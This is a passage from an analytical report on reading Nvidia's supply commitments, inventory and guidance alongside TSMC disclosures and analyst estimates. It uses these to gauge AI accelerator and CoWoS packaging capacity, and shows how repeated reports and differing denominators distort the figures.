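Prepayments would be especially useful, but they are hard to find in Nvidia's recent accounts. Nvidia listed about $5 billion of prepaid supply and capacity agreements in January 2024, but its filing for July 2026 has no separate line for them. Any prepayments are now included in "prepaid expenses and other assets", which used $6.5 billion of cash in the first half of fiscal 2027. Even if all of that went to suppliers as deposits, it would equal only about 2% of Nvidia's supply commitments at the end of the period.

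Customers also pay Nvidia in advance. In the six months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia received $15.6 billion of advances and counted $13.0 billion as revenue. It held $2.8 billion of advances at the end of that period, about 3% of a quarter's revenue. A forecaster who looked only at this balance would miss most of the advances, because Nvidia turns them into sales so quickly.

The breakdown of inventory is better evidence of production than the total. Between January and July, Nvidia's raw materials rose from $3.8 billion to $11.3 billion and its unfinished goods from $8.8 billion to $13.4 billion, while finished goods fell from $8.8 billion to $6.9 billion. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress attributed the increase in total inventory to the coming launch of Vera Rubin. The breakdown supports that explanation, since weak sales would more likely have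 increased finished goods. However, companies normally value inventory at cost, so more expensive memory raises the figure even if the number of parts stays the same. Converting these amounts into numbers of chips also requires an estimate of what each part costs.

Nvidia writes down the value of stock that it doesn't expect to sell at a profit. It makes a separate provision for goods that it has ordered but no longer needs, because it may still have to pay for them. In July 2026 it had set aside $2.1 billion for these excess orders, less than 1% of its supply commitments. At that time, managers expected to use nearly everything they had agreed to buy.

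### What the commitments include

Nvidia had $95.2 billion of supply-related commitments in January 2026, according to its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results*. The total grew to $119 billion in April, $279 billion in July and, as Shilov reports, $390 billion in October.

The July commitments, mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities, cover current and future data center products. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026), a Korean news agency report, attributes them mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Nvidia doesn't give separate amounts for memory, wafers, packaging and other capacity, so outsiders can't use the total to estimate how many CoWoS wafers it has reserved.

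In its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to April, Nvidia expected to pay most of the $119 billion by the end of January 2027, but the payment schedule was very different three months later.

| Due in | Commitments on 26 April 2026 | Commitments on 26 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 (to January 2027) | $95 billion | $92 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | Included below | $87 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | Included below | $88 billion |
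| Fiscal 2030 and later | Included below | $12 billion |
| All years after fiscal 2027 | $24 billion | $187 billion |
| Total | $119 billion | $279 billion |

The amount due by January 2027 barely changed, while the amount due later rose almost eightfold and accounted for the entire $160 billion increase in the total. Nvidia had certainly agreed to new near-term purchases, because it had paid three months of bills and still owed nearly as much by that date. But a forecaster who counted the $160 billion as extra supply for 2026 would have greatly overestimated that year's supply.

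Even the near-term commitments don't translate directly into sales. Nvidia's cost of revenue, which is what it spends on the products it sells, was about $29 billion in the October quarter. Its guidance for revenue and profit margins implies about $37 billion in the January quarter. The total is $66 billion, compared with $92 billion of commitments for the same six months. Unless Nvidia postponed some purchases, the other $26 billion or so would have to go into inventory, advance payments or production for later quarters.

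Nvidia also doesn't say how many of its agreements it can still cancel or adjust, so it is unclear how much of the total is binding. The firm portion would be $186 billion if a third of the $279 billion were still adjustable, and $93 billion if two thirds were. Comparing Nvidia with its rivals is also difficult, because US regulators stopped requiring a standard table of contractual obligations in 2021 and another company's total might include only firm orders.

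### Price, volume and years

Nvidia's total can grow because it agrees to buy more each year or signs contracts for more years, or because its suppliers raise their prices. Nvidia hasn't published a breakdown. The table shows how much volume, over all years combined, would have grown under different price increases.

| Average price increase since April | Increase in volume by July ($279 billion) | Increase in volume by October ($390 billion) |
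|---|---|---|
| None | 134% | 228% |
| 25% | 88% | 162% |
| 50% | 56% | 118% |
| 100% | 17% | 64% |

Memory prices were rising. On the August call, Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices would rise further the following year. She expected gross margin, the share of revenue left after product costs, to fall from 75% in the July quarter to between 71% and 72% in the January quarter. If Nvidia's prices and product mix stayed the same, its average product costs would rise by about 14% at the midpoint of that range, from 25 cents to 28.5 cents per dollar of sales.

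Nvidia also planned to raise its prices from the start of fiscal 2028 and expected a margin of 72 to 73% after that. If it charged 20% more for the same products, that margin would imply costs about 32% above those of the July quarter. For costs to double at that margin, it would have to charge roughly 80% more. Prices in the contracts therefore seem unlikely to have doubled on average, but they may have risen faster than this calculation suggests, because memory probably makes up more of the commitments than of Nvidia's product costs. The payment schedule is stronger evidence. All of the increase in commitments by July was for later years, so longer contracts probably explain more of it than higher prices do.

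Several headlines blurred these distinctions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* presents the increase in all supply commitments as the total for memory. *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*, also from Tom's Hardware, says supply commitments rose by nearly $250 billion in one quarter. It probably compared April's $119 billion of supply commitments with July's $366 billion total, which also included cloud services, leases and investments. The $530 billion appears to be that total plus a further $56 billion of commitments and $108.5 billion of guarantees, mostly for OpenAI's data center in Ohio. Nvidia had promised suppliers only about half of the $530 billion.

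Shilov puts total commitments "to suppliers and customers" at $540 billion in November. This total probably covers different things from the August total of $530 billion, because it is only 2% higher even though supply commitments alone had grown by 40%.

### Delivery dates

Some of the capacity Nvidia has arranged doesn't exist yet. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced expanded agreements with six suppliers: TSMC, Foxconn, the packaging companies Amkor and SPIL, and the substrate makers Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics. Substrates are the bases on which chip packages sit.

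Kinsus plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia "by more than 3.5x over current levels". Production should begin in the second half of 2027, but the target for the additional capacity is the third quarter of 2028. If packaging and testing take a couple of months, the full effect of the expansion would reach Nvidia's sales around the end of 2028, more than two years after the announcement. The target for SPIL's new packaging capacity is mid-2029, so its full effect would reach Nvidia's sales in the second half of that year.

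Neither project can add much to Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, apart from whatever Kinsus produces in its first months. The size of Kinsus's expansion is also ambiguous. If Kinsus now makes 100 substrates for Nvidia, growth "by" 3.5 times would take it to 450, but many people use the phrase to mean 350. Kinsus is only one of Nvidia's substrate suppliers, so even the larger figure wouldn't raise Nvidia's total substrate supply by the same proportion, let alone its supply of accelerators, which also need memory and logic dies.

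The timing of payments doesn't show when production will start. A supplier that needs money for a new factory may ask for part of the payment years before it delivers anything, while a supplier with an existing production line may bill only on delivery. Payments to both could appear in the same year of Nvidia's schedule.

### Commitments that didn't become sales

Nvidia has misjudged demand before. In 2022, after a long shortage of graphics cards, its gaming revenue fell by 44% in a single quarter. It took $1.34 billion of charges that quarter, mostly for stock and orders it no longer expected to need. Its provisions for stock and excess purchase obligations came to about $2.2 billion for the full fiscal year. Nvidia's earlier commitments had accurately recorded what it agreed to buy, but customers then bought less than it expected.

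The H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules for China, was a different kind of failure. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 in China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter. It had expected to lose $5.5 billion but found that it could reuse some of the materials. The following quarter, it reversed $180 million of the charge, or 4%.

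Some H20s were already finished chips, which a count of production would have included, but others existed only as purchase obligations. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia made provisions of $2.3 billion for inventory and $3.0 billion for excess purchase obligations, covering the H20 and other products. Together these equaled 12% of its revenue. Demand did not return when US policy softened. In Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said that sizable purchase orders "never materialized" in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, and blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

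In both cases, Nvidia recorded the provision only after its expectations had changed. Its small provision for excess orders in July 2026 is therefore good evidence that managers were confident, but it can't rule out a later fall in demand.

Nvidia appears to have committed itself to suppliers for much longer than most customers have committed themselves to Nvidia, so its customer contracts offer limited protection. In July it reported $187 billion of supply commitments falling due after January 2027, but only $3.2 billion of future revenue from customer contracts longer than a year. Customers had already paid or owed nearly all of that $3.2 billion, for items such as support. The figure excludes contracts of a year or less, which probably include most hardware orders, and it predates an August announcement that Amazon would install 2 million more Nvidia processors by mid-2028.

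Nvidia can afford the risk of committing to more supply than it needs. If it needed 10% less than the $390 billion it had committed to by October, and had to pay for all of the excess, it would lose $39 billion, about half its operating profit of $77.5 billion for the October quarter. The same incentive leads high-margin customers to reserve more than they expect to use, and is a good reason not to read Nvidia's commitments as a sales forecast.

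### What TSMC reports

TSMC publishes its revenue every month, which makes it one of the earliest sources of hard data on chip production from the supplier's side. Every quarter it also reports the number of wafers shipped and breaks down revenue by process generation, product type and region.

Dividing revenue by process is useful because nearly all AI accelerators use the most advanced generations. In 2025 the 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre generations brought in roughly 60% of TSMC's wafer revenue, but that includes phone and computer processors. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin systems and its Vera processors use both generations, so even one product line can fall into two categories. If 3-nanometre revenue rose by $2 billion in a quarter and each wafer cost $20,000, TSMC would have sold about 100,000 more wafers, but it would be unclear how many were for Nvidia and how many for a new iPhone.

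TSMC also reports the share of revenue from each customer that accounts for at least 10%, but doesn't name the customers. In 2024 the two largest accounted for 22% and 12%, and analysts generally assume these were Apple and Nvidia. These shares can't be used as estimates of capacity allocations. Nvidia's share of advanced packaging, for example, must have been far higher than 12%, since most of TSMC's customers don't use CoWoS.

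Customers sometimes pay TSMC deposits to retain capacity, and its accounts include the total. The total doesn't identify the customers or separate wafers from packaging. Changes in it are also hard to interpret. TSMC may return a deposit or deduct it from the customer's bills as it delivers orders, so the balance can fall because customers are using the capacity they reserved or because they no longer want to reserve any.

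Packaging is the largest gap in these accounts. TSMC doesn't publish the capacity of its CoWoS lines or the number of wafers they process. Its annual accounts list wafer revenue separately but combine packaging revenue with revenue from testing, mask making, design services and royalties. Executives have sometimes given more detail, as in January 2025, when they said that advanced packaging had provided over 8% of revenue in 2024, or about $7 billion. Converting that sum into wafers requires an average price, which TSMC keeps secret, and the sum may include packaging for phones.

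TSMC describes its investment plans just as broadly, saying that 10 to 20% of its capital spending in 2025 would go on advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items. On a budget of about $41 billion, that is roughly $4 billion to $8 billion, and only part of it would have paid for new CoWoS lines. Outsiders have to rely on analysts and the press for estimates of CoWoS capacity.

### Guidance from management

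Companies also publish forecasts of their own results, known as guidance. In August 2026, Kress said Nvidia expected revenue to grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, and called this "a supply-constrained outlook". Fortune (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said the whole supply chain was "running flat out". Managers see order books and supplier schedules that outsiders don't, so their view deserves considerable weight, although it isn't a neutral measurement.

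Kress compared the 70% growth in supply with customers' forecasts, which she said pointed to "our growth doubling next year". An analyst on the call took this to mean demand would grow by 100%. On that reading, Nvidia would supply 170 units for every 200 customers wanted, or 85% of demand. Chen's report that Nvidia could meet only about 70% of demand therefore probably mistook a growth rate for a share of demand. If customers had inflated their forecasts by just 18%, Nvidia's supply would cover their real needs. Huang said growth without the supply limits would be "a lot higher", but the evidence for this is the same customer forecasts.

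Huang said that Nvidia had never guided a full year ahead before. He said one purpose of the guidance was to give customers, shareholders and suppliers the same view, because they were all committing resources. A confident forecast can encourage memory makers to expand and customers to order early, both of which help Nvidia.

The next forecast calls for similar caution. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia raised the figure to 75% in November, days after Huang resigned and while its share price was falling. Kress, by then also interim chief executive, had an obvious reason to reassure investors. But the increase may well have been justified, since Nvidia had also added $111 billion of supply commitments.

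Managers also have reason to forecast cautiously, because investors punish companies that miss their targets. Nvidia forecast $78 billion of revenue for the quarter to April 2026 and reported $81.6 billion, 5% more. It forecast $108 billion for the quarter to October and reported $115.8 billion, 7% more. These results suggest that Nvidia's quarterly forecasts tend to be low, but it has no comparable record for forecasts a year ahead.

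Nvidia's supply commitments provide a partial check on the forecast of 75% growth. Its results and guidance imply revenue of about $424 billion in fiscal 2027, so the forecast implies $741 billion in fiscal 2028. At a margin of 72.5%, the products would cost about $204 billion. In July, Nvidia had commitments of $87 billion for fiscal 2028, or 43% of that cost. Stock built up in fiscal 2027 and agreements signed since July would cover some of the rest. Kress said on the August call that the commitments gave Nvidia confidence in its growth, which is reasonable, but in July they covered less than half the cost of meeting the forecast.

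Demand also depends partly on financial support from Nvidia. Kress expected about a quarter of the next year's business to come from AI labs that Nvidia would support through measures such as investments and guarantees. If Nvidia withdrew that support, some of these labs might be unable to pay for the chips they had asked for.

Forecasters can also misread guidance by treating revenue growth as growth in chips. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, 12% more than in the previous quarter. But that quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so revenue per week would rise by only 4%. In fiscal 2028, higher prices will account for some of the growth. If Nvidia charged 10% more for the same products, revenue growth of 75% would require only 59% more units.

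The change of product makes the comparison even harder. Kress put Nvidia's revenue at about $25 billion for each gigawatt of Blackwell systems and $40 billion for each gigawatt of Vera Rubin, which includes more of Nvidia's own processors and networking equipment. If Nvidia sold only Blackwell in fiscal 2027 and only Vera Rubin in fiscal 2028, 75% more revenue would mean 9% more gigawatts. The actual increase in gigawatts should be larger because both years will include both products. Computing power should grow faster than gigawatts because Vera Rubin does more work with the same electricity.

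## Analysts' and press estimates of packaging capacity

TSMC mostly gives growth rates when it discusses CoWoS capacity in public. In May 2024, it planned to expand capacity by 60% a year through 2026, which would roughly quadruple it in three years, according to *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (Shilov, 2024). By October 2024, it expected capacity to double in both 2024 and 2025, which would quadruple it in two years. In May 2026, it put growth at more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, TrendForce reported.

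Outsiders can't convert these growth rates into wafer capacity without knowing the starting capacity. Growth of 80% a year for five years multiplies capacity by about 19, so TSMC would reach 165,000 wafers a month in 2027 if it started from 8,700 in 2022, and 200,000 if it started from 10,600. On the October 2025 call, managers declined to give specific numbers when an analyst asked for the 2026 capacity plan, according to VectorShift's summary. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that a year later chief executive C.C. Wei described the expansion as nearly 25 construction projects around the world. That count includes wafer factories as well as packaging plants.

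### Supply-chain checks

Banks, research firms and trade papers estimate packaging capacity mainly by talking to TSMC's suppliers, which analysts call "supply-chain checks". Equipment makers are especially useful because TSMC has to tell them its plans well in advance. *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (btarunr) cites an October 2024 report by MoneyDJ, a Taiwanese financial news site, that TSMC had already ordered machines it would need in 2026.

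An analyst who learns how many machines a supplier will deliver can multiply that number by the wafers each machine can process. If a supplier expects to deliver 30 machines to TSMC, each handling 1,000 wafers a month, and no other company makes that type of machine, TSMC is probably adding capacity for 30,000 wafers a month. The estimate rises to 50,000 if the supplier has 60% of the market, and to 60,000 if it has half. MoneyDJ names two suppliers of wet-processing machines for CoWoS, so each would have to guess the other's orders. Morgan Stanley describes ASMPT as the only supplier of one kind of bonding machine, so ASMPT should know all the orders for that step. Even then, some machines may replace old ones rather than add capacity.

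Suppliers often learn of TSMC's plans from forecasts, which are less firm than orders. Early in 2026 TSMC gave suppliers an estimate of the equipment it would need in 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026). In July it still hadn't decided how to divide the orders among them, and *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) put delivery times at seven to nine months or more. If installation and testing take another three months, TSMC has to order a machine by about February 2027, and possibly by December 2026, to use it in December 2027. Like other buyers, TSMC also has reason to overstate its needs so that suppliers will be ready.

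| Source | What it can see | What it has to guess | What it gains from being quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment makers | TSMC's orders for their own machines, and some forecasts | Rivals' orders; how many wafers TSMC will process on each machine | Expectations of growth support their share prices |
| Packaging subcontractors | Work that TSMC or its customers send them | How much TSMC's own lines can process | News of a shortage brings in customers |
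| Banks | Talks with many suppliers and customers, plus their own models of chip demand | Anything those companies keep confidential | Clients who trade on their research |
| Research firms | Similar talks, often repeated every quarter | The same | Subscriptions |
| Trade papers | What sources tell them, and progress at building sites | Whether the source knows the whole plan | Readers and subscriptions |

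DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reports that TSMC's CoWoS lines are full and that it gives priority to AI accelerators, so orders to package server processors are moving to the subcontractors ASE, SPIL and Amkor. This is good evidence that TSMC is turning work away, but it doesn't establish TSMC's capacity, because subcontractors would see the same overflow whether TSMC could process 120,000 wafers a month or 140,000.

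A plant's floor space sets an upper limit on its packaging capacity. One estimate in a discussion on SemiWiki, a chip industry website, was that TSMC's AP8 plant in Tainan had room for 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. But TSMC planned to use part of the building for other kinds of packaging. If CoWoS got half the space, the plant would add only 20,000 to 25,000 wafers a month of CoWoS capacity.

Banks also estimate packaging capacity from the number of chips that will need packaging. Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025) describes a note in which Morgan Stanley reported that TSMC would add 20,000 wafers a month of 3-nanometre capacity, and argued that packaging had to keep up. The bank raised its forecast of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 from 100,000 wafers a month to at least 120,000–130,000. A rough calculation gives a similar increase. If each logic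 wafer yields 42 working dies and each accelerator uses two, 20,000 wafers are enough for 420,000 accelerators. At 16 accelerators per CoWoS wafer, TSMC would need about 26,000 more CoWoS wafers a month. It would need half as many if half the new logic wafers were for phones or other products that don't use CoWoS.

The same note repeated "Overweight" ratings, which recommend a stock to investors, on two equipment makers and two packaging and testing companies. A higher capacity forecast supports those ratings, because TSMC would have to buy more machines. The forecast has held up well, and some later estimates are higher.

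Morgan Stanley estimated in April 2026 that announced data center projects would need 259,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027, and concluded that TSMC's planned capacity was sufficient, according to Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley* (2026). If capacity grew steadily from 125,000 to 165,000 wafers a month over the year, TSMC could process about 1.74 million wafers, and these projects would use about 15% of them. TSMC could evidently supply these projects, but whether there would be a shortage depends on how much other customers ordered.

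TSMC's own comments on scarcity also deserve some caution, because talk of scarcity helps justify price increases. Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026 while responding to competition from Intel's packaging technology (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By October, TSMC was reportedly considering a 20% price increase (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). Capacity is probably scarce, given the overflow to subcontractors, but "tight" describes supply relative to demand and doesn't indicate how many wafers TSMC can process.

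### The record of forecasts

Estimates for the end of 2026 have converged during the year. In March, Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, estimated 125,000 wafers a month. The bank Mizuho later raised its forecast from 120,000 to 140,000, citing demand for server processors, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). Equipment makers said TSMC had originally planned 110,000 but would exceed 130,000, according to Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000 for the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028.

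Earlier forecasts were much further apart. The table lists monthly CoWoS capacity at TSMC alone. Where a report gives only a year, the figure is probably for the end of that year.

| Published | Origin | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | MoneyDJ, relayed by btarunr | 80,000 | 100,000–120,000, possibly 140,000–150,000 | |
| October 2024 | DIGITIMES | Over 65,000 | | |
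| December 2024 | Commercial Times, relayed by TrendForce | | 90,000 | |
| About June 2025 | DIGITIMES | About 70,000 (implied) | 88,000 | |
| November 2025 | Morgan Stanley, relayed by Deep News | | 120,000–130,000 | |
| March 2026 | IDC, in Zeng | | 125,000 | |
| April 2026 | Morgan Stanley, relayed by Wallstreetcn | | | 160,000–170,000 (2027) |
| July 2026 | Mizuho, relayed by TechNews | | 140,000 | |
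| July 2026 | Equipment makers, relayed by Eastmoney | 70,000 | Over 130,000 | At least 200,000 (2027) |
| September 2026 | TechNews, relayed by AsiaAI.FYI | | 130,000 | 260,000 (2028) |

TSMC has published no figure against which these numbers can be checked. Some of the reports call their number a TSMC plan or target, but they did not get it from a TSMC publication. A forecast for 2025 can therefore only be compared with later estimates, which range from about 65,000 to 80,000. If the equipment makers' estimate of 70,000 is right, MoneyDJ's forecast was 14% too high. MoneyDJ may have started from a higher base. It put 2024 capacity at 35,000 to 40,000, and doubling that, as TSMC had promised, gives 70,000 to 80,000.

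The forecasts for the end of 2026 didn't improve steadily as the date approached. MoneyDJ's upper range, published 26 months ahead, now looks closer than the 88,000 that DIGITIMES published about 18 months ahead. If TSMC finishes the year at 130,000, it will have 48% more capacity than DIGITIMES expected. DIGITIMES attributed the slower growth it forecast to weaker growth in Nvidia's shipments of high-end processors. MoneyDJ was more likely to be close because its two ranges together ran from 100,000 to 150,000.

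Some of the revisions reflect changes in TSMC's plans. An early estimate that correctly reported its plan for 110,000 by the end of 2026 would still have been about 15% too low. The same could happen with estimates for 2027. TSMC may have raised its target in the three months between Morgan Stanley's estimate of 160,000–170,000 and the equipment makers' estimate of 200,000. The equipment makers considered 200,000 a low figure, and some in the market hoped for 240,000–260,000 by the end of 2027.

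Other disagreements come from counting different things. TrendForce reported in mid-2026 that TSMC could reach 120,000–140,000 wafers a month that year and that subcontractors could add 50,000–60,000, bringing the industry close to 200,000. A figure of 200,000 could therefore refer to the whole industry in 2026 or to TSMC alone in 2027. Morgan Stanley also expected TSMC to have capacity for 28,000 wafers a month in 2027 for SoIC, which stacks chips on top of each other. Adding these to the bank's CoWoS forecast gives 188,000–198,000, so a report that gives this total for "advanced packaging" could seem to contradict the CoWoS forecast even though it uses the same estimates.

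Growth rates cause similar confusion. In 2025 DIGITIMES expected TSMC's monthly capacity to grow by 26% during 2026, and global annual capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging to grow by 48%, to 1.313 million wafers. These figures are compatible even if subcontractors grew no faster than TSMC, because the annual figure includes the effect of growth during 2025. If TSMC went from about 37,500 wafers a month to 70,000 during 2025, and then to 88,000 during 2026, its average monthly capacity would rise from about 54,000 in 2025 to 79,000 in 2026, or 47%.

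### The order-cut reports of early 2025

In January 2025 several reports suggested that demand for AI chips was weakening. According to Saleem in *Morgan Stanley*, The Information reported that Microsoft, Google and Meta had reduced their orders for Nvidia's Blackwell servers because of overheating and other faults. DigiTimes then reported, citing sources inside TSMC, that Blackwell orders there were unchanged. Both reports could have been accurate, because if one cloud company cut back during a shortage, Nvidia could sell the chips to another without changing its own orders at TSMC.

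*TSMC CoWoS Order Cut Rumors Resurface*, by XYang2023, gives a machine translation of an article about a narrower forecast by Nomura analyst Ming-Tsung Cheng. Cheng expected Nvidia to cut its orders for CoWoS-S, one variant of the process, by as much as 80% at TSMC and UMC, another Taiwanese foundry. He estimated that the cut would remove 50,000 units a year, presumably wafers, and cost TSMC 1 to 2% of its revenue. The reduction would be about 8% of the roughly 600,000 CoWoS wafers that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. Cheng still expected AI to drive TSMC's growth and kept his "Buy" rating.

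Morgan Stanley found that AMD and Broadcom were giving up CoWoS-S capacity because of weaker demand. It added that Nvidia had asked TSMC to convert this capacity to another variant, CoWoS-L, and that total demand for CoWoS was steady. TrendForce's *TSMC Faces Order Cut Fears* (2025) put the CoWoS-S reductions in its headline but also reported that total demand was unchanged.

The variants differ in the interposer, the layer that connects the chips. CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon, while CoWoS-L uses small silicon bridges inside a larger interposer made mostly of other materials. Nvidia used CoWoS-S for its Hopper chips, such as the H100, and CoWoS-L for Blackwell. As it replaced Hopper with Blackwell, its CoWoS-S orders were bound to fall.

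Suppose Nvidia planned to order 62,500 CoWoS-S wafers and 200,000 CoWoS-L wafers, then changed the plan to 12,500 and 260,000. Its total would rise by 4%, but a supplier that worked only on CoWoS-S would see orders fall by 80%. An analyst who spoke mostly to such suppliers could report in good faith that Nvidia's orders had collapsed.

Counting finished accelerators can also give the wrong impression of demand for logic wafers. A CoWoS wafer holds roughly 29 H100s but only about 16 Blackwell accelerators, which are larger and contain two logic dies each. If Nvidia switched 50,000 CoWoS wafers from H100s to Blackwell, it would get 800,000 accelerators instead of 1.45 million. But it would use 1.6 million logic dies instead of 1.45 million, so its demand for logic wafers would probably rise.

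The banks also seem to have disagreed about whether a planned product, the GB300A, used CoWoS-S or CoWoS-L. Cheng gave weak demand for the GB300A as one reason for the fall in CoWoS-S orders, which makes sense only if it used CoWoS-S. Morgan Stanley reported that Nvidia wanted more CoWoS-L capacity to make it. Nvidia may have changed the design, or one of the banks may have been wrong.

On TSMC's earnings call of 16 January (TSMC, 2025), Wei called the order cuts a rumor and said orders were still increasing, but did not say by how many wafers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the same day that Nvidia was moving to CoWoS-L and that its total orders were growing, according to The Bamboo Works' *TSMC profits from AI development no matter which way political winds blow*. GuruFocus' *Nvidia to Reduce CoWoS-S Capacity, Focus on CoWoS-L Technology* reports that the independent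 analyst Ming-Chi Kuo had also described the fall in CoWoS-S as a deliberate change. Wei and Huang had good reason to reassure investors, but their account is compatible with Nomura's, because Cheng had forecast a cut in only one variant.

Later sales support them. In February 2025, TechPowerUp (2025) reported an Economic Daily News forecast that Nvidia would ship more than 2 million Blackwell units that year. In October 2025, Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs in four quarters. He was counting dies, so this is about 3 million accelerators, or 50% more than the forecast if its "units" were accelerators. Those four quarters don't match the calendar year exactly, and Nvidia hasn't published a count for 2025. Its quarterly data center revenue grew from $39.1 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $51.2 billion in the three months to October. The change of variant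 therefore explains Nvidia's smaller CoWoS-S orders much better than a fall in demand does. AMD and Broadcom may still have needed less capacity than they had booked.

### Reports that share an origin

Several publications can repeat a figure that all of them got from one place. For the October 2024 forecast of 80,000, a reader could easily have counted four sources when there was only one. btarunr credits TrendForce in the headline but attributes the figure in the article to MoneyDJ, which cited unnamed supply-chain sources. TechSpot attributed MoneyDJ's forecasts for 2026 to the "industry rumor mill".

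TrendForce is particularly easy to misread because it has both a research team and a news desk. The news desk says it operates independently of the researchers, and its articles often summarise Taiwanese newspapers. In December 2024 and again in January, it reported Commercial Times' forecast of 90,000 for the end of 2026. Both reports relayed the same newspaper estimate, which TrendForce's researchers had not necessarily endorsed. TrendForce and TechPowerUp also both relayed the Economic Daily News report about Blackwell.

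Counting repeated forecasts as separate estimates distorts the average. Suppose four articles repeat a forecast of 80,000 and a fifth gives an independent forecast of 65,000. The average across the five articles is 77,000, while the average of the two original forecasts is 72,500. The repetition also makes 80,000 look like a consensus.

The wording of an estimate can change as it is reported, as happened with the figure of 200,000 for 2027. Eastmoney, a Chinese financial website, took the story from the news agency Cailianshe, which credited DIGITIMES. DIGITIMES had spoken to equipment makers, who said they were relying on information from TSMC. The Chinese summary describes 200,000 as an expansion target. Chen's English article for DIGITIMES, published the same day, refers to monthly output and attributes the figure to "market chatter". A capacity target is weaker evidence of production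 than either "capacity" or "output" suggests, because TSMC still has to install the machines and then have enough work to fill them.

A reader can trace a figure by following each article's credit back to a person or company with direct knowledge, or to an anonymous source. Searching in Chinese helps because many of the original reports are Taiwanese. For example, a search for "CoWoS 20萬片" (200,000 wafers) leads to the DIGITIMES story. The reader can then check whether the original figure is a plan or an estimate, which date it refers to, and whether it includes subcontractors or other kinds of packaging.

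AsiaAI.FYI, which uses AI to translate and summarise Asian technology news, credits the forecast of 260,000 to TechNews and gives the date as "by 2028", which could mean the start or the end of that year. If TSMC reached 260,000 at the start of 2028, its capacity would have doubled in one year. If it reached that level at the end, capacity would have grown by about 41% a year. Some in the market had hoped for as much as 260,000 by the end of 2027, so the forecast may repeat that older figure with a later date.

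Estimates by different authors can come from the same source if the authors spoke to the same suppliers. Many of the 2026 estimates of around 130,000 may be based on what TSMC told its equipment makers. If so, their agreement is good evidence of what TSMC was planning, but it adds little evidence that the lines will be running by December.

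## What a share of capacity is a share of

Reports about chip supply often give a customer's share of capacity instead of the number of wafers it has booked. That share is the customer's volume divided by a total, and analysts can use many different totals as the denominator. Two analysts who agree on how many wafers Nvidia has booked can therefore publish shares of 56% and 74% without either making an arithmetic mistake.

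### One booking, several percentages

*NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* (Zuhair) cites a DigiTimes report that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, and describes this as more than half of TSMC's capacity. The table divides 850,000 by four totals.

| Total for 2026 | Wafers | 850,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's year-end rate for twelve months (127,000 × 12) | 1.524 million | 56% |
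| CoWoS and similar packaging at all companies | 1.313 million | 65% |
| TSMC's average rate for twelve months (96,000 × 12) | 1.152 million | 74% |
| CoWoS alone, without similar packaging | 0.945 million | 90% |

The 56% and the 74% differ only because the first is a share of TSMC's capacity at the end of the year and the second is a share of its average capacity over the year. If TSMC expanded steadily from 65,000 wafers a month to 127,000, its capacity would average 96,000. Nvidia's booking covers the whole year, so the average is the better comparison.

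The other two totals come from DIGITIMES, which expected other companies' similar, "CoWoS-like" processes to provide 28% of the 1.313 million wafers. The forecast dates from about June 2025, probably before the booking. DIGITIMES assumed that TSMC would end 2026 at only 88,000 wafers a month, so the 65% and 90% compare the booking with an outdated plan.

The 74% has a different weakness, because it is correct only if TSMC processes every wafer Nvidia has booked. In *AI Supply Chain*, a Morgan Stanley research note, Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026) estimate that Nvidia will use 875,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, with 680,000 from TSMC, 165,000 from the packaging companies Amkor, ASE and SPIL, and 30,000 unassigned. If TSMC also processed about four-fifths of the 850,000 booked wafers, Nvidia would use about 59% of TSMC's average capacity. Zuhair's "more than half" is therefore reasonable for 2026,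 but the booking is not evidence for the "several years ahead" in the headline.

### Kinds of denominator

The Morgan Stanley note has enough detail to calculate Nvidia's share of CoWoS in several ways. It puts the combined capacity of all companies at 93,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 170,000 a month at the end of 2026. The averages in the table assume steady growth between those dates.

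| Nvidia's wafers in 2026 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 875,000 at all companies | Demand from all customers, 1.479 million | 59% |
| 875,000 at all companies | Average capacity over the year, 1.578 million | 55% |
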